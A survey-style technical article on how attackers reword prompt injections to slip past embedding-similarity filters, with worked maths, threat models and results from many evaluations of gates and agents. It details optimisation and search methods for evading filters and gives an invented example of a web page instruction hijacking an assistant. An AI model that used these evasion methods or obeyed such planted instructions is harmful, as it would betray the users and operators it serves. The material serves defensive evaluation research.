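# Adaptive paraphrase attacks on embedding-similarity defences against prompt injection

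## Prompt injection and filters that compare meanings

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker supplies text that gets the model to follow the attacker's instruction instead of the task its user or operator set. The model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents the software fetches all as text, and current models do not reliably separate instructions they should obey from material they should only read. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, notes that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications in every edition since 2023.

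One common defence places a filter in front of the model. A similarity gate is a filter that turns text into numbers representing its meaning, scores how close the text is to a reference, and allows or blocks it by comparing that score with a fixed threshold. A stored-example gate uses known attacks or clean texts as the reference. A task-relevance gate uses the user's task, keeping content close to it and dropping the rest. Perturb-and-vote defences, such as SmoothLLM, instead run several randomly altered copies of an input through the model and act on the majority result.

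In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in content the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or the result of a software tool. Suppose a user asks an assistant how long to boil an egg, and the assistant retrieves a cooking page whose owner has added a line asking any AI that reads it to reply with an advertisement for saucepans instead of answering. If the model complies, the user gets the advertisement and probably never sees the line that caused it. Damianakis and Psounis list a more harmful use of the same mechanism, a working exploit that extracted private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a single click by the victim.

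A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, defeating the model's safety training, and a prompt injection by its method, overriding trusted instructions. Some attacks are both. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks no safety rule. If a model has no assigned task, a user who talks it into giving dangerous advice has only jailbroken it.

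Much of the evidence on similarity gates comes from jailbreak tests and may not carry over to prompt injection. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran three released detectors at fixed thresholds on both kinds of attack. They missed 14%, 1% and 8% of the jailbreak prompts, but 69%, 69% and 97% of the injections that sat inside a document and merely changed the form of the model's answer, such as its language. These detectors are trained classifiers, not similarity gates. But Biswas argues that they react to harmful content more than to the presence of an instruction, and if so, any filter that judges text by its subject matter would have the same weakness.

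### From words to a score

The simplest filters search for phrases from known attacks, so an attacker can get past them by swapping in synonyms. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, found this weakness across rule-based tools. Comparing meanings was supposed to close this gap. According to *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a store of attack embeddings should catch paraphrases, work across languages, and improve whenever the operator adds a new attack, with no retraining. *MELON* (2025), a defence that compares the actions an AI agent proposes in two parallel runs, also uses similarity instead of exact matching, because two actions can serve the same purpose in different words.

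An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts of similar meaning tend to get nearby lists. The length of the list does not depend on the length of the text. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) compares three embedding models, which produce lists of 384, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers.

Most gates compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

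cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In an invented example, an input has the embedding a = (1, 2, 2) and a stored attack has the embedding b = (2, 1, 2). Their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and each list has length √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A second stored attack, with the embedding c = (2, 2, −1), has a similarity to the input of (2 + 4 − 2)/9, or about 0.44, and a third, with the embedding d = (2, −2, 1), has a similarity of exactly 0.

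A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. Doubling every number in a would not change the value, because only direction counts. This suits sentence embeddings, which carry meaning mainly in their direction, according to *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers* (2026). *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) omits its test results for straight-line distance because cosine similarity performed much better.

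Now write e(x) for the embedding of an input x, and r₁ to rₙ for the reference texts. The generic gate computes

s(x) = max { cos(e(x), e(r₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(rₙ)) }

and blocks x when s(x) > τ, where τ is the threshold. In the worked example the score is 0.89, the largest of the three similarities. A gate with τ = 0.80 blocks the input and a gate with τ = 0.90 lets it through. Taking the maximum means that one close match is enough, which is also the matching rule in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025).

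Real systems differ in what they compare a prompt with. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) scores a prompt against the three stored jailbreaks nearest to it, while *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) measures how far a prompt has moved from a clean counterpart. When the reference is a clean text or the user's task, the gate blocks inputs whose similarity to it is too low, rather than too high.

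A filter that compares prompts with stored attacks can only work if attacks have similar embeddings, and early evidence on that was mixed. Ayub and Majumdar embedded 467,057 prompts, about 24% of them malicious, and plotted them in two dimensions by three methods. None of the plots clearly separated malicious from harmless prompts, but two-dimensional plots can hide differences, and one of these kept only about a quarter of the variation in the data. The best classifier they trained on the full embeddings reached precision and recall of about 0.87, so the embeddings did contain usable information about attacks. A lookup against stored examples covers a narrower range of attacks than a trained classifier because, as Munirathinam points out, it cannot catch an attack whose meaning is unlike any stored example.

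### Setting the threshold

Any choice of threshold is a trade-off between missing attacks and blocking legitimate messages. In an invented example, a gate scores ten messages. Five attacks score 0.93, 0.86, 0.78, 0.71 and 0.58, and five legitimate messages score 0.81, 0.69, 0.55, 0.42 and 0.30. The legitimate message at 0.81 might come from a teacher asking for an explanation of prompt injection for a class.

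| Threshold (invented scores) | Attacks missed, of 5 | Honest messages blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 |

No threshold brings both columns to zero, because the teacher's message scores higher than three of the attacks. Getting both to zero would require a better scoring method.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) measured the same trade-off in PromptGuard, a trained classifier from Meta. At its default threshold, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of injections and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 1.0% of harmless inputs reduced the share of injections it caught to 12.8%. Jacob and colleagues doubted that any provider would accept a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use.

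A filter's false positive rate is the share of honest inputs that it blocks. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate can mean that most blocked messages are honest. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages a day, 10 of which are attacks. A filter that has a false positive rate of 1% and catches 8 of the attacks would also block about 100 honest messages, so only about 7% of the messages it blocked would be attacks. Shire and Kim (2026) made this calculation in *PIDS-Bench* for a detector they had trained. The share of flagged inputs that were attacks fell from 89.3% with nine honest inputs per attack to 7.0% with 999.

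Long documents are more likely to be wrongly flagged if the filter cuts them into overlapping windows and flags the whole document when any window scores too high. If each of N windows has a false positive rate p and the windows are treated as independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a clean document is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a 1% rate per window becomes 98% for the document.

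A detector's false positive rate also depends on the kind of text it is measured on. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary standalone prompts, then applied the same threshold to clean emails and tables. One detector flagged 40% of them, and the other two flagged 15% and 3%. Researchers often report how many attacks a filter catches at a 1% false positive rate, and those figures can make the filter look better than it is. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), for example, sets the 1% threshold using the same honest texts it tests on. The paper acknowledges this advantage, which no operator would have.

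Chang and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. One asked the model to play a travel guide in Rome and plan a day of sightseeing. The system's store of "jailbreaks", taken from a public collection, contained a close match that was also a request for a travel itinerary.

### What the attacker knows

Security researchers, including Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, customarily classify attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box according to what the attacker knows. Against a similarity gate, a white-box attacker knows the whole defence, including its embedding model, stored examples and threshold. The attacker can therefore compute the score of any wording privately and send only a version that passes. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) studies a detector that reads a model's internal states, and assumes the attacker has equivalent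 knowledge of its reference embeddings, the directions it checks and its thresholds.

A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues distinguish attackers who receive numerical scores with each reply from those who see only the final output. Scores are much more useful for probing a filter because they show whether the last change of wording helped, even when the text is still on the wrong side of the threshold. A refusal shows only that the text hasn't passed.

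Grey-box attackers fall in between. Munirathinam's threat model is an example, although he does not use the term. His attacker has the detector's source code and thresholds but not the private state of each installation, such as its accumulated history of attacks. For a stored-example gate, that history may be the operator's most valuable secret.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the particular defence in place to design or optimise the attack against it. A static attack is fixed beforehand. Shire and Kim's benchmark is static by design. Its attacks come from a fixed set, and nobody revises them after seeing the detector's output. Nasr and colleagues argue that defences should be tested against an adaptive attacker with ample computing power, since otherwise the result may reflect the attacker's limits rather than the defence's strength.

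Injections can succeed far more often when attackers revise them in response to the agent. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), researchers tested injections on seven AI agents across 1,024 tasks. The original injections, sent unchanged, succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts per task and revised the text in response to the agent, success rose to 30.66% against Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five. Testing only the fixed injections would have made all seven agents look nearly safe. The experiment didn't include similarity gates, so it gives no estimate of how well they would resist these attacks.

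### Getting past the filter and getting results

Researchers who test filters report two rates that are easy to confuse. The evasion rate is the share of attacks that the filter lets through, regardless of what the model then does. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that pass every defence and make the model do what the attacker wants. When both rates are calculated over the same attacks, the success rate cannot exceed the evasion rate and is often far lower.

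Published work does not consistently distinguish "attack success rate" from "evasion rate". Shire and Kim explicitly define attack success as evasion only, because they want to study the filter in isolation. *AttackEval* (2026) uses "attack success rate" for an evasion rate, the share of prompts that reach the model unfiltered.

Chang and colleagues found that far more reworded jailbreak prompts evaded a similarity lookup than produced a jailbreak. They had a language model replace words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts for up to 20 rounds, stopping once a prompt's similarity score fell below the threshold. Of these prompts, 232 (16.1%) got past the similarity lookup. Only 48 (3.3%) got past the whole input filter, which also checks prompts against descriptions of known attack strategies, and 20 (1.4%) produced a jailbreak. The original prompts were more successful, with 6.9% passing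 the input filter and 4.9% producing a jailbreak. Chang and colleagues suggest that the changes that lowered similarity also removed what made the prompts effective. Their procedure did not check whether the prompts remained effective during rewriting, so the 1.4% is the success rate for an attacker who tries only to lower the similarity score.

Biswas found the same tension with prompt injections and a trained classifier, Prompt-Guard-2. An automatic rewriter produced four rewordings of each of 91 injections, and Biswas kept the one the classifier scored as least suspicious. The classifier's miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, but the share of injections that worked on a small open model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%. Biswas writes that "evasion alone is not an attack." Rewriting weakened some injections less than others. Those that told the model to put emoji in its answer had worked every time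 before rewriting, and 77% of the versions chosen to evade a second classifier still worked, though the sample was only 13.

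## How an attacker rewrites an instruction to pass the gate

When an attacker chooses rewordings only for their low scores, as Biswas did, the rewordings lose much of their effect on the model. A more capable attacker looks for a wording that passes the filter and still works.

### Two requirements at once

Suppose the attacker wants a model to take some particular action, such as forwarding an email. Let X be the set of wordings that ask for that action, p(x) the probability that the model takes it after reading the wording x, and s(x) the gate's similarity score for x. Against a gate that blocks scores above a threshold τ, the attacker's problem is to

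maximise p(x) over all x in X, subject to s(x) ≤ τ.

If the gate's reference is a clean text or the user's task, the constraint becomes s(x) ≥ τ. In both cases, the attacker only has to reach the allowed side of the threshold and gains nothing by going further.

In an invented example, a gate with τ = 0.85 compares three wordings with its stored attacks.

| Wording (invented figures) | Similarity to nearest stored attack | Chance the model obeys | Does it pass? |
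|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.8 | No |
| B | 0.81 | 0.7 | Yes |
| C | 0.74 | 0.3 | Yes |

The attacker chooses B. Wording A would work best, but the gate blocks it before it reaches the model. Wording C is further below the threshold than it needs to be, and its chance of success is less than half of B's. The gate therefore lowers this attacker's chance of success only from 0.8 to 0.7. A stricter threshold of 0.80 would let only C through and lower the chance to 0.3, but it would also block more legitimate messages.

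Biswas kept the lowest-scored of four rewordings, which here would mean choosing C. Even so, about one injection in six yielded a rewording that passed the filter and worked, against both Prompt-Guard-2 and a second classifier, ProtectAI-v2. Biswas treats this share as a lower bound because a stronger optimiser or more attempts would raise it. Chang and colleagues' synonym rewriter would have taken whichever of B or C came up first.

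Researchers often replace the constraint with a weighted sum, which is easier to optimise. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker minimises

α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect.

L_attack is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model starts the attacker's action, so it shrinks as that becomes more likely. L_detect shrinks as the detector becomes more likely to classify the text as harmless, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms. *BASIS* (2026) proposes a detector based on a model's attention patterns and tests it against attacks with the same kind of combined objective.

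If an attacker ranks the three invented wordings by p(x) − w × s(x), the top choice depends on the weight w. When w is below about 1.4, wording A ranks first, and the gate blocks it. B ranks first only when w is between about 1.4 and 5.7, and C ranks first above that. An attacker who knows the threshold can skip this tuning and discard any wording the gate would block.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so p(x) has to be an average over many possible situations. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) write it as an expectation over users' requests and private data, which the attacker estimates using invented requests and data. For each scenario, they generated 2,000 synthetic conversations, optimised injections on some and measured success on others.

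An attacker who doesn't know the user's task can succeed about as often as one who does. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared injections tailored to one known task with injections meant to work across many. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best tailored attack succeeded 44.6% of the time and the best general one 45.2%. But general injections optimised against the stronger GPT-5 on office, banking and messaging tasks never worked on travel tasks, which the search had not included.

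### The search

The attacker searches for the best wording because no formula yields it directly. A language model generates several rewordings of an instruction. The attacker scores them on a private copy of the gate, drops those it would block, and tries the rest on a model to see how often each one works. The best ones become the starting point for the next round. The search ends when a wording works reliably enough or the budget runs out.

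Published searches differ mainly in how they keep track of candidates. Hofer and colleagues adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which develops several lines of rewording in parallel and abandons the weaker ones. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts and diagnoses why they failed before it writes the next one. The attacker has no copy of the filter and tests each candidate on the complete defended agent, so a successful candidate has both passed the filter and worked on the agent.

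Measuring the effect on the model is harder than measuring the score, because the gate returns an exact number while the model may obey a text on one run and ignore it on the next. Hofer and colleagues guided their search with a second language model that judged how far the agent had complied with each injection. On Qwen3-4B, this judge flagged every attack that had worked, but only 52.3% of the attacks it flagged had worked, so a search that relies on such a judge will keep many wordings that have no effect.

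Success also depends on how capable the model writing the injections is. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the writer, the success rate of general injections against Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, while that of injections tailored to a single task fell from 44.6% to 36.6%. Refusals may explain part of the difference, because safety-trained models sometimes decline to write attacks. In some cases, GPT-5-mini wrote an injection that warned the target model not to trust it.

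### What gradients, scores and verdicts add

A white-box attacker can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the result. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient-based method, uses them to choose which tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to swap. Text can't change by small amounts, so the attacker can only use gradients to find promising swaps and then has to test each one. GCG usually leaves the instruction unchanged and surrounds it with tokens that mean little to a human reader.

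With this access, Zhan and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against eight defences, using 100 injection cases on agents built on two small open models. The attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. One trained detector flagged 61% of the original injections, but it flagged 1% of the optimised injections in the tests on one agent and 10% on the other.

Later results suggest that gradients help less than expected. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, which uses only the target's replies, on 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing agents. Against Qwen3-4B, the best GCG attack succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%, and GCG took more computing time. In a smaller test, they replaced the gradient-based suggestions with random ones. The random version did slightly better, if anything, succeeding about 33% of the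 time against 25% with gradients. However, these gradients came from the agent's own model, and the tests included no filter. Gradients of a similarity score come from the embedding model, which is usually far smaller, and they may be more useful there.

Exact scores from the gate help an attacker get past it, even without gradients. But in Shi and colleagues' study of Gemini, more detailed feedback from the model did not reduce the number of queries needed to manipulate it. Two of their attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 used the model's output probabilities, while their version of TAP used only its text. TAP usually reached similar success with fewer queries.

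An attacker who sees only whether each attempt succeeded can give an injection a rough score by counting its successes across different situations. One success may be luck, but an injection that succeeds in seven of ten situations is probably better than one that succeeds in two. The attacker in *AutoDojo* works this way, with only six rounds and without knowing which defence is in place. PIGuard, a trained classifier, blocked all of the benchmark's standard injections against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but after the six rounds Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of 28.0%. On an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%.

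Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same classifier by feeding its confidence score back into their search. They also used a different agent model and budget, so access to the score may account for only part of the difference.

These results imply that keeping a similarity gate's stored examples secret slows an attacker down but may not stop them. The attacker can find a wording that passes using only the gate's verdicts, without learning what the stored examples are.

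### Repeated tries and a gate that always gives the same answer

Even a gate that blocks 95% of rewordings is likely to let one through if the attacker tries enough of them. In an invented example where each rewording passes independently with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 0.92. With 90 rewordings it is about 0.99. To succeed, the attacker also needs the model to obey a wording that passes. If the model obeys only 30% of those wordings, each try succeeds with probability 0.015, and the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is about 0.53.

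Rewordings from a single rewriter resemble one another and tend to fail together, so their chances of passing the gate are not independent. If each round had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 rounds would get about 64% of prompts past a gate, whereas Chang and colleagues got 16.1% past theirs with up to 20 rounds of synonym replacement.

A similarity gate is normally deterministic, so the same text always gets the same score. An attacker who has a copy of the gate can make all 50 tries on their own computer, where the operator can't notice or limit them. A wording that passes on the copy will also pass on every system with the same settings until someone changes them. If the gate altered each input at random before scoring it, a pass on the copy would not guarantee a pass on the operator's system.

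Without a copy of the gate, the attacker must test wordings on the live system, where the operator can count attempts, slow them down or look for clusters of similar messages. Determinism still helps the attacker, because a wording that passes once will pass again.

Even an injection that has worked on a model before may fail on it the next time. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, replayed the exact inputs from 62 successful attacks. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same models, but in only 11.8% against other models. An attacker with a copy of the gate but only a substitute for the target model can therefore be sure of passing the gate, but much less sure that the injection will work.

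The same benchmark measures how much attackers gain from repeated attempts. It has 21 scenarios, each with a task for the model, some text that the attacker controls and an automatic check for failure. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender did not. After one round, attackers had succeeded in 0.0% of contests against Opus, 0.0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. After 15 rounds the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising. Jain and colleagues' ICML conference abstract gives a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

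Fifteen rounds give an attacker more attempts as well as more information, so the rise could come from the extra attempts alone. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues ran a further test on three scenarios in which every attacker had 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not see them won none. The test was small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it suggests that most of the rise came from learning from failures.

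Memory also helped the defender. In another test on three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests against a defender that started afresh each round, and in 17 of 54 against one that kept the exchange in memory. A plain similarity gate scores each input separately, so it has no such memory.

Some defences fail only after a long series of attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated campaigns of 500 rounds that tried to make models disclose protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so a 200-round test would have missed the failure. By contrast, a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

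### How much adaptation changes measured results

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that adaptation matters by attacking 12 published defences with gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. In the original evaluations, attack success was close to zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence, a model trained to ignore instructions in the data it reads, attack success rose from 2% with a standard set of injections to 96% with automated search. Against another defence, MELON, an attacker who knew its design succeeded 95% of the time.

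On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. Three of the study's four stand-alone filters were trained classifiers and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary, so none is known to be a similarity gate. The study therefore shows that text filters can fail when attackers adapt to them, but it gives no success rate for attacks on gates that compare embeddings.

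*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences, using the most successful attack of each kind for each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

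These figures probably overstate the effect. To save computing time, He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases they had picked as vulnerable, but they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. Some of the increase may reflect easier cases. Jain and colleagues' comparison of one round with 15 avoids this problem because both rates come from the same contests.

Shi and colleagues at Google write that testing Gemini 2.5 only with old injections would have led them to the wrong conclusion about its robustness. They trained the model on injections that had worked in earlier tests, then tried 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when they ran TAP afresh against Gemini 2.5, it found an injection that stole a passport number through a calendar tool in 94.6% of test conversations. A similar attack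 through email succeeded in 53.6%. The 18% and 94.6% come from different test cases, so they are not directly comparable.

The training did help. An attack that appends random-looking tokens succeeded in 98.6% of the calendar tests on Gemini 2.0 and in none on Gemini 2.5. Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success in the calendar tests from 94.6% to 6.2%.

Adaptive attacks are not always stronger than fixed ones. Shi and colleagues also tested eight defences around Gemini 2.0 with three attack methods, optimising injections against both the defended and undefended models. In eight of the 24 combinations of defence and attack, the injections optimised against the undefended model worked better. The researchers suspect that some defences give the attacker's search a noisy signal without making the model any safer. A defence can therefore look strong because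 the search failed, so testers need to try existing attacks as well as adaptive ones.

Testing with weak attacks can also rank defences wrongly. *Heads of Security* (2026) compares two white-box attacks on a model with and without a defence called SecAlign. The weaker attack, which was not adapted to the defences, succeeded 71% of the time with SecAlign and 55% without it, which made the defence look harmful. The stronger, adapted attack succeeded at nearly the same rate in both cases, 83% with SecAlign and 82% without it.

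In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and found that those restricting what an agent may do held up better than those judging how a text reads. Rewording had little effect on CaMeL and ROPE, the two that track where information comes from, as long as their rules were correct. CaMeL also made the agent much worse at ordinary tasks. Filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Attacks against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 54.2% of such cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the action and its details. Ma and colleagues explain that in the open-ended cases an injection can look like ordinary data instead of an instruction.

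Models have become harder to attack since the first of these studies. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that injections from a public contest among human attackers now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes and their best results while searching for injections. In 100 simulated tasks, it found injections that worked even on models that had looked robust in public tests. All the models they tested became noticeably less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack.

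The results of testing a similarity gate also depend on which model rewrites the instruction. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to replace words with synonyms, and a current model might get past the same gate much more often.

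## Gates that compare an input with stored examples

A stored-example gate has five parts: a store of texts, a way of dividing the incoming text, a search for the closest stored examples, a threshold, and a rule for what happens when a score crosses it.

Operators fill the store mostly with published attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* describes collecting prompts from public repositories, research datasets and in-house attack exercises, and embedding them with the same model. Chang and colleagues took about 2,400 jailbreak prompts from three public collections. An attacker can download the same public collections and so partly predict what even a secret store contains.

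The store also needs wide coverage. Ayub and Majumdar trained several classifiers on embeddings. One that draws a single flat boundary ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 64% of the time, compared with 76% for one that can mark out many small regions. This suggests that attacks are scattered across many regions and that a lookup needs an example in each.

Dividing the text helps because the embedding of a whole document blends a short instruction with everything around it, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, measured this effect in LLM Guard, an open-source tool whose trained classifier can check a prompt whole or sentence by sentence. Checking each sentence separately raised the share of attacks caught from 99.9% to 100%, and the share of harmless prompts flagged from 12.7% to 15.7%.

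In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a single graphics card with 40 GB of memory could search six million stored requests with almost no added delay. Computing the embeddings took most of the time.

### Databases of known attacks

Vigil and Rebuff are open-source tools whose checks include comparing a prompt with known attacks. Vigil raises an alarm if any stored attack is within a set cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) of the prompt. Rebuff retrieves the 20 nearest attacks and uses the highest similarity among them, which amounts to the same rule.

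Gakh and Bahsi tested both tools on direct prompt injections that try to make a model reveal its operator's instructions. They wrote 1,000 attacks in each of 11 styles and kept only those that worked on their own application, a document assistant running on GPT-3.5. They loaded both tools' stores with the same public examples, mainly prompts that tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions. The default thresholds set off many false alarms, so they chose new ones, a similarity of about 0.83 for both tools.

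At those thresholds, Vigil's lookup caught 85.9% of the attacks and Rebuff's 87.5%, and each flagged 1% or less of 1,000 harmless prompts. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same prompts they tested. The results varied widely by style.

| Style of attack | Vigil lookup | Rebuff lookup | Rebuff lookup, extended store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 85.9% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
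| With an order to ignore earlier instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With letters swapped for lookalike symbols | 55.9% | 71.8% | 99.7% |
| With a long run of repeated characters | 62.5% | 71.2% | 75.9% |

Vigil's and Rebuff's lookups both caught every attack written in the same style as their stored examples. Swapping letters for symbols got 44% of attacks past Vigil's lookup, although a person could still read them. When the researchers added examples with swapped letters to Rebuff's store, it caught nearly all attacks of that kind, but its detection of attacks with repeated characters rose by less than five percentage points. Adding examples mostly helps against attacks of the same style, so operators have to keep adding them as new styles appear.

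How a tool uses the lookup's result matters as much as the lookup itself. In these tests, Vigil raised an alarm only if its lookup and its trained classifier both flagged a prompt, or if either of two other checks did. If the lookup missed an attack, the classifier's result therefore usually made no difference. The classifier alone caught 98.6% of the attacks but flagged 5% of harmless prompts, while the whole tool caught 83.8% and flagged no harmless prompts. Rebuff raised an alarm if any one of its checks flagged a prompt. After Gakh and Bahsi fixed two of those checks, it caught 98.1% of the attacks and flagged 3.4% of harmless prompts.

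Munirathinam reports a small adaptive test that also supports flagging an input if any one detector flags it. An attack tailored to one of his detectors cut its detection rate from 100% to 0%, but his full set of detectors still caught all 20 attacks.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* tests a vector lookup end to end. With the lookup in place, about 25% to 30% of 74 elaborate prompts still succeeded against the larger of the small open models. The paper warns that attackers could craft prompts to minimise similarity to the stored examples, but it does not test such prompts.

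### Drift from a clean copy

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (ZEDD) doesn't need a list of known attacks. It compares a text x with a clean version of the same text, x′, and computes

drift(x, x′) = 1 − cos(e(x), e(x′)).

If removing the malicious part changes the embedding a lot, the drift is high and the gate flags the text. To find the threshold, ZEDD fits two bell curves to the drift scores of a large batch, one for clean texts and one for injected texts, and starts from the point where

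w_clean × f_clean(drift) = w_injected × f_injected(drift).

Here f is the height of each curve and w is the estimated share of texts belonging to it. A further search adjusts the threshold to keep false positives near 3%.

The test data came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft dataset of emails that members of the public wrote to manipulate an AI email assistant. GPT-3.5 wrote a clean version of each email. The researchers trained four embedding models to place clean pairs close together and injected pairs far apart, then tested them on 51,603 new pairs, half of them injected. The smallest model caught 81.8% of injections and flagged 1.7% of clean pairs. The other three caught between 94.5% and 94.8% of injections and flagged 2.2%, 2.3% and 5.5% of clean pairs.

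These are good results for a static test, but three features of the test make them hard to apply to a working system. ZEDD's threshold search is set to flag about half of all inputs, which suited a test in which half were attacks. An operator whose mail is almost all legitimate would have to change that setting, and would have few injected emails for estimating the second curve.

The test also supplied both texts in every pair. A deployed system has to write the clean copy itself when an email arrives. If it uses a language model to do this, the model has to read the attacker's text first, so the attacker can influence both sides of the comparison.

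The most serious problem is that the "clean" copies can still contain the attacker's request. The paper prints five examples, one for each type of attack, and this happens in four of them. GPT-3.5 removed the fake system markers, the scrambled text or the claims of authority, but left the request for the message that the attacker wanted the assistant to send. For pairs like these, drift measures how much disguise the attacker used. A plainly worded request might come through the cleaning almost unchanged, so its drift would be close to zero.

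The researchers did not test ZEDD against attackers who knew about it. They acknowledge that someone could manipulate a prompt to get past it "on the embedding level" and recommend it only as a first line of defence.

### Linking the fragments of one attack

Sun and colleagues built TwinGate to detect jailbreaks that a store of known attacks can't catch. The attacker splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, sends them from different accounts, and combines the answers. A would-be arsonist, for example, might ask separately about old wiring and overloaded circuits. No single question resembles an attack, and the questions don't closely resemble one another.

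TwinGate's store therefore holds every request the service has received, and the gate looks for requests that serve the same harmful purpose. An ordinary embedding model wouldn't place such requests together, so the researchers trained one to do it. For each malicious fragment i, training minimises

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σ_p log [ exp(z_i · z_p / T) / Σ_j exp(z_i · z_j / T) ].

P(i) is the set of other texts from the same attack, p runs over that set, and j runs over everything else in the training batch, including harmless requests. Each z is an embedding scaled to length 1, so the dot products are cosine similarities. The constant T controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

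In a made-up batch with T = 0.1, a fragment has a similarity of 0.2 to its only partner and 0.6 to one harmless request, so the fraction inside the logarithm is about 0.02 and the loss is about 4.0. If training moves those similarities to 0.8 and 0.3, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to about 0.01. Harmless requests never act as the starting point i, so training pushes malicious fragments away from them without pulling them into clusters with each other.

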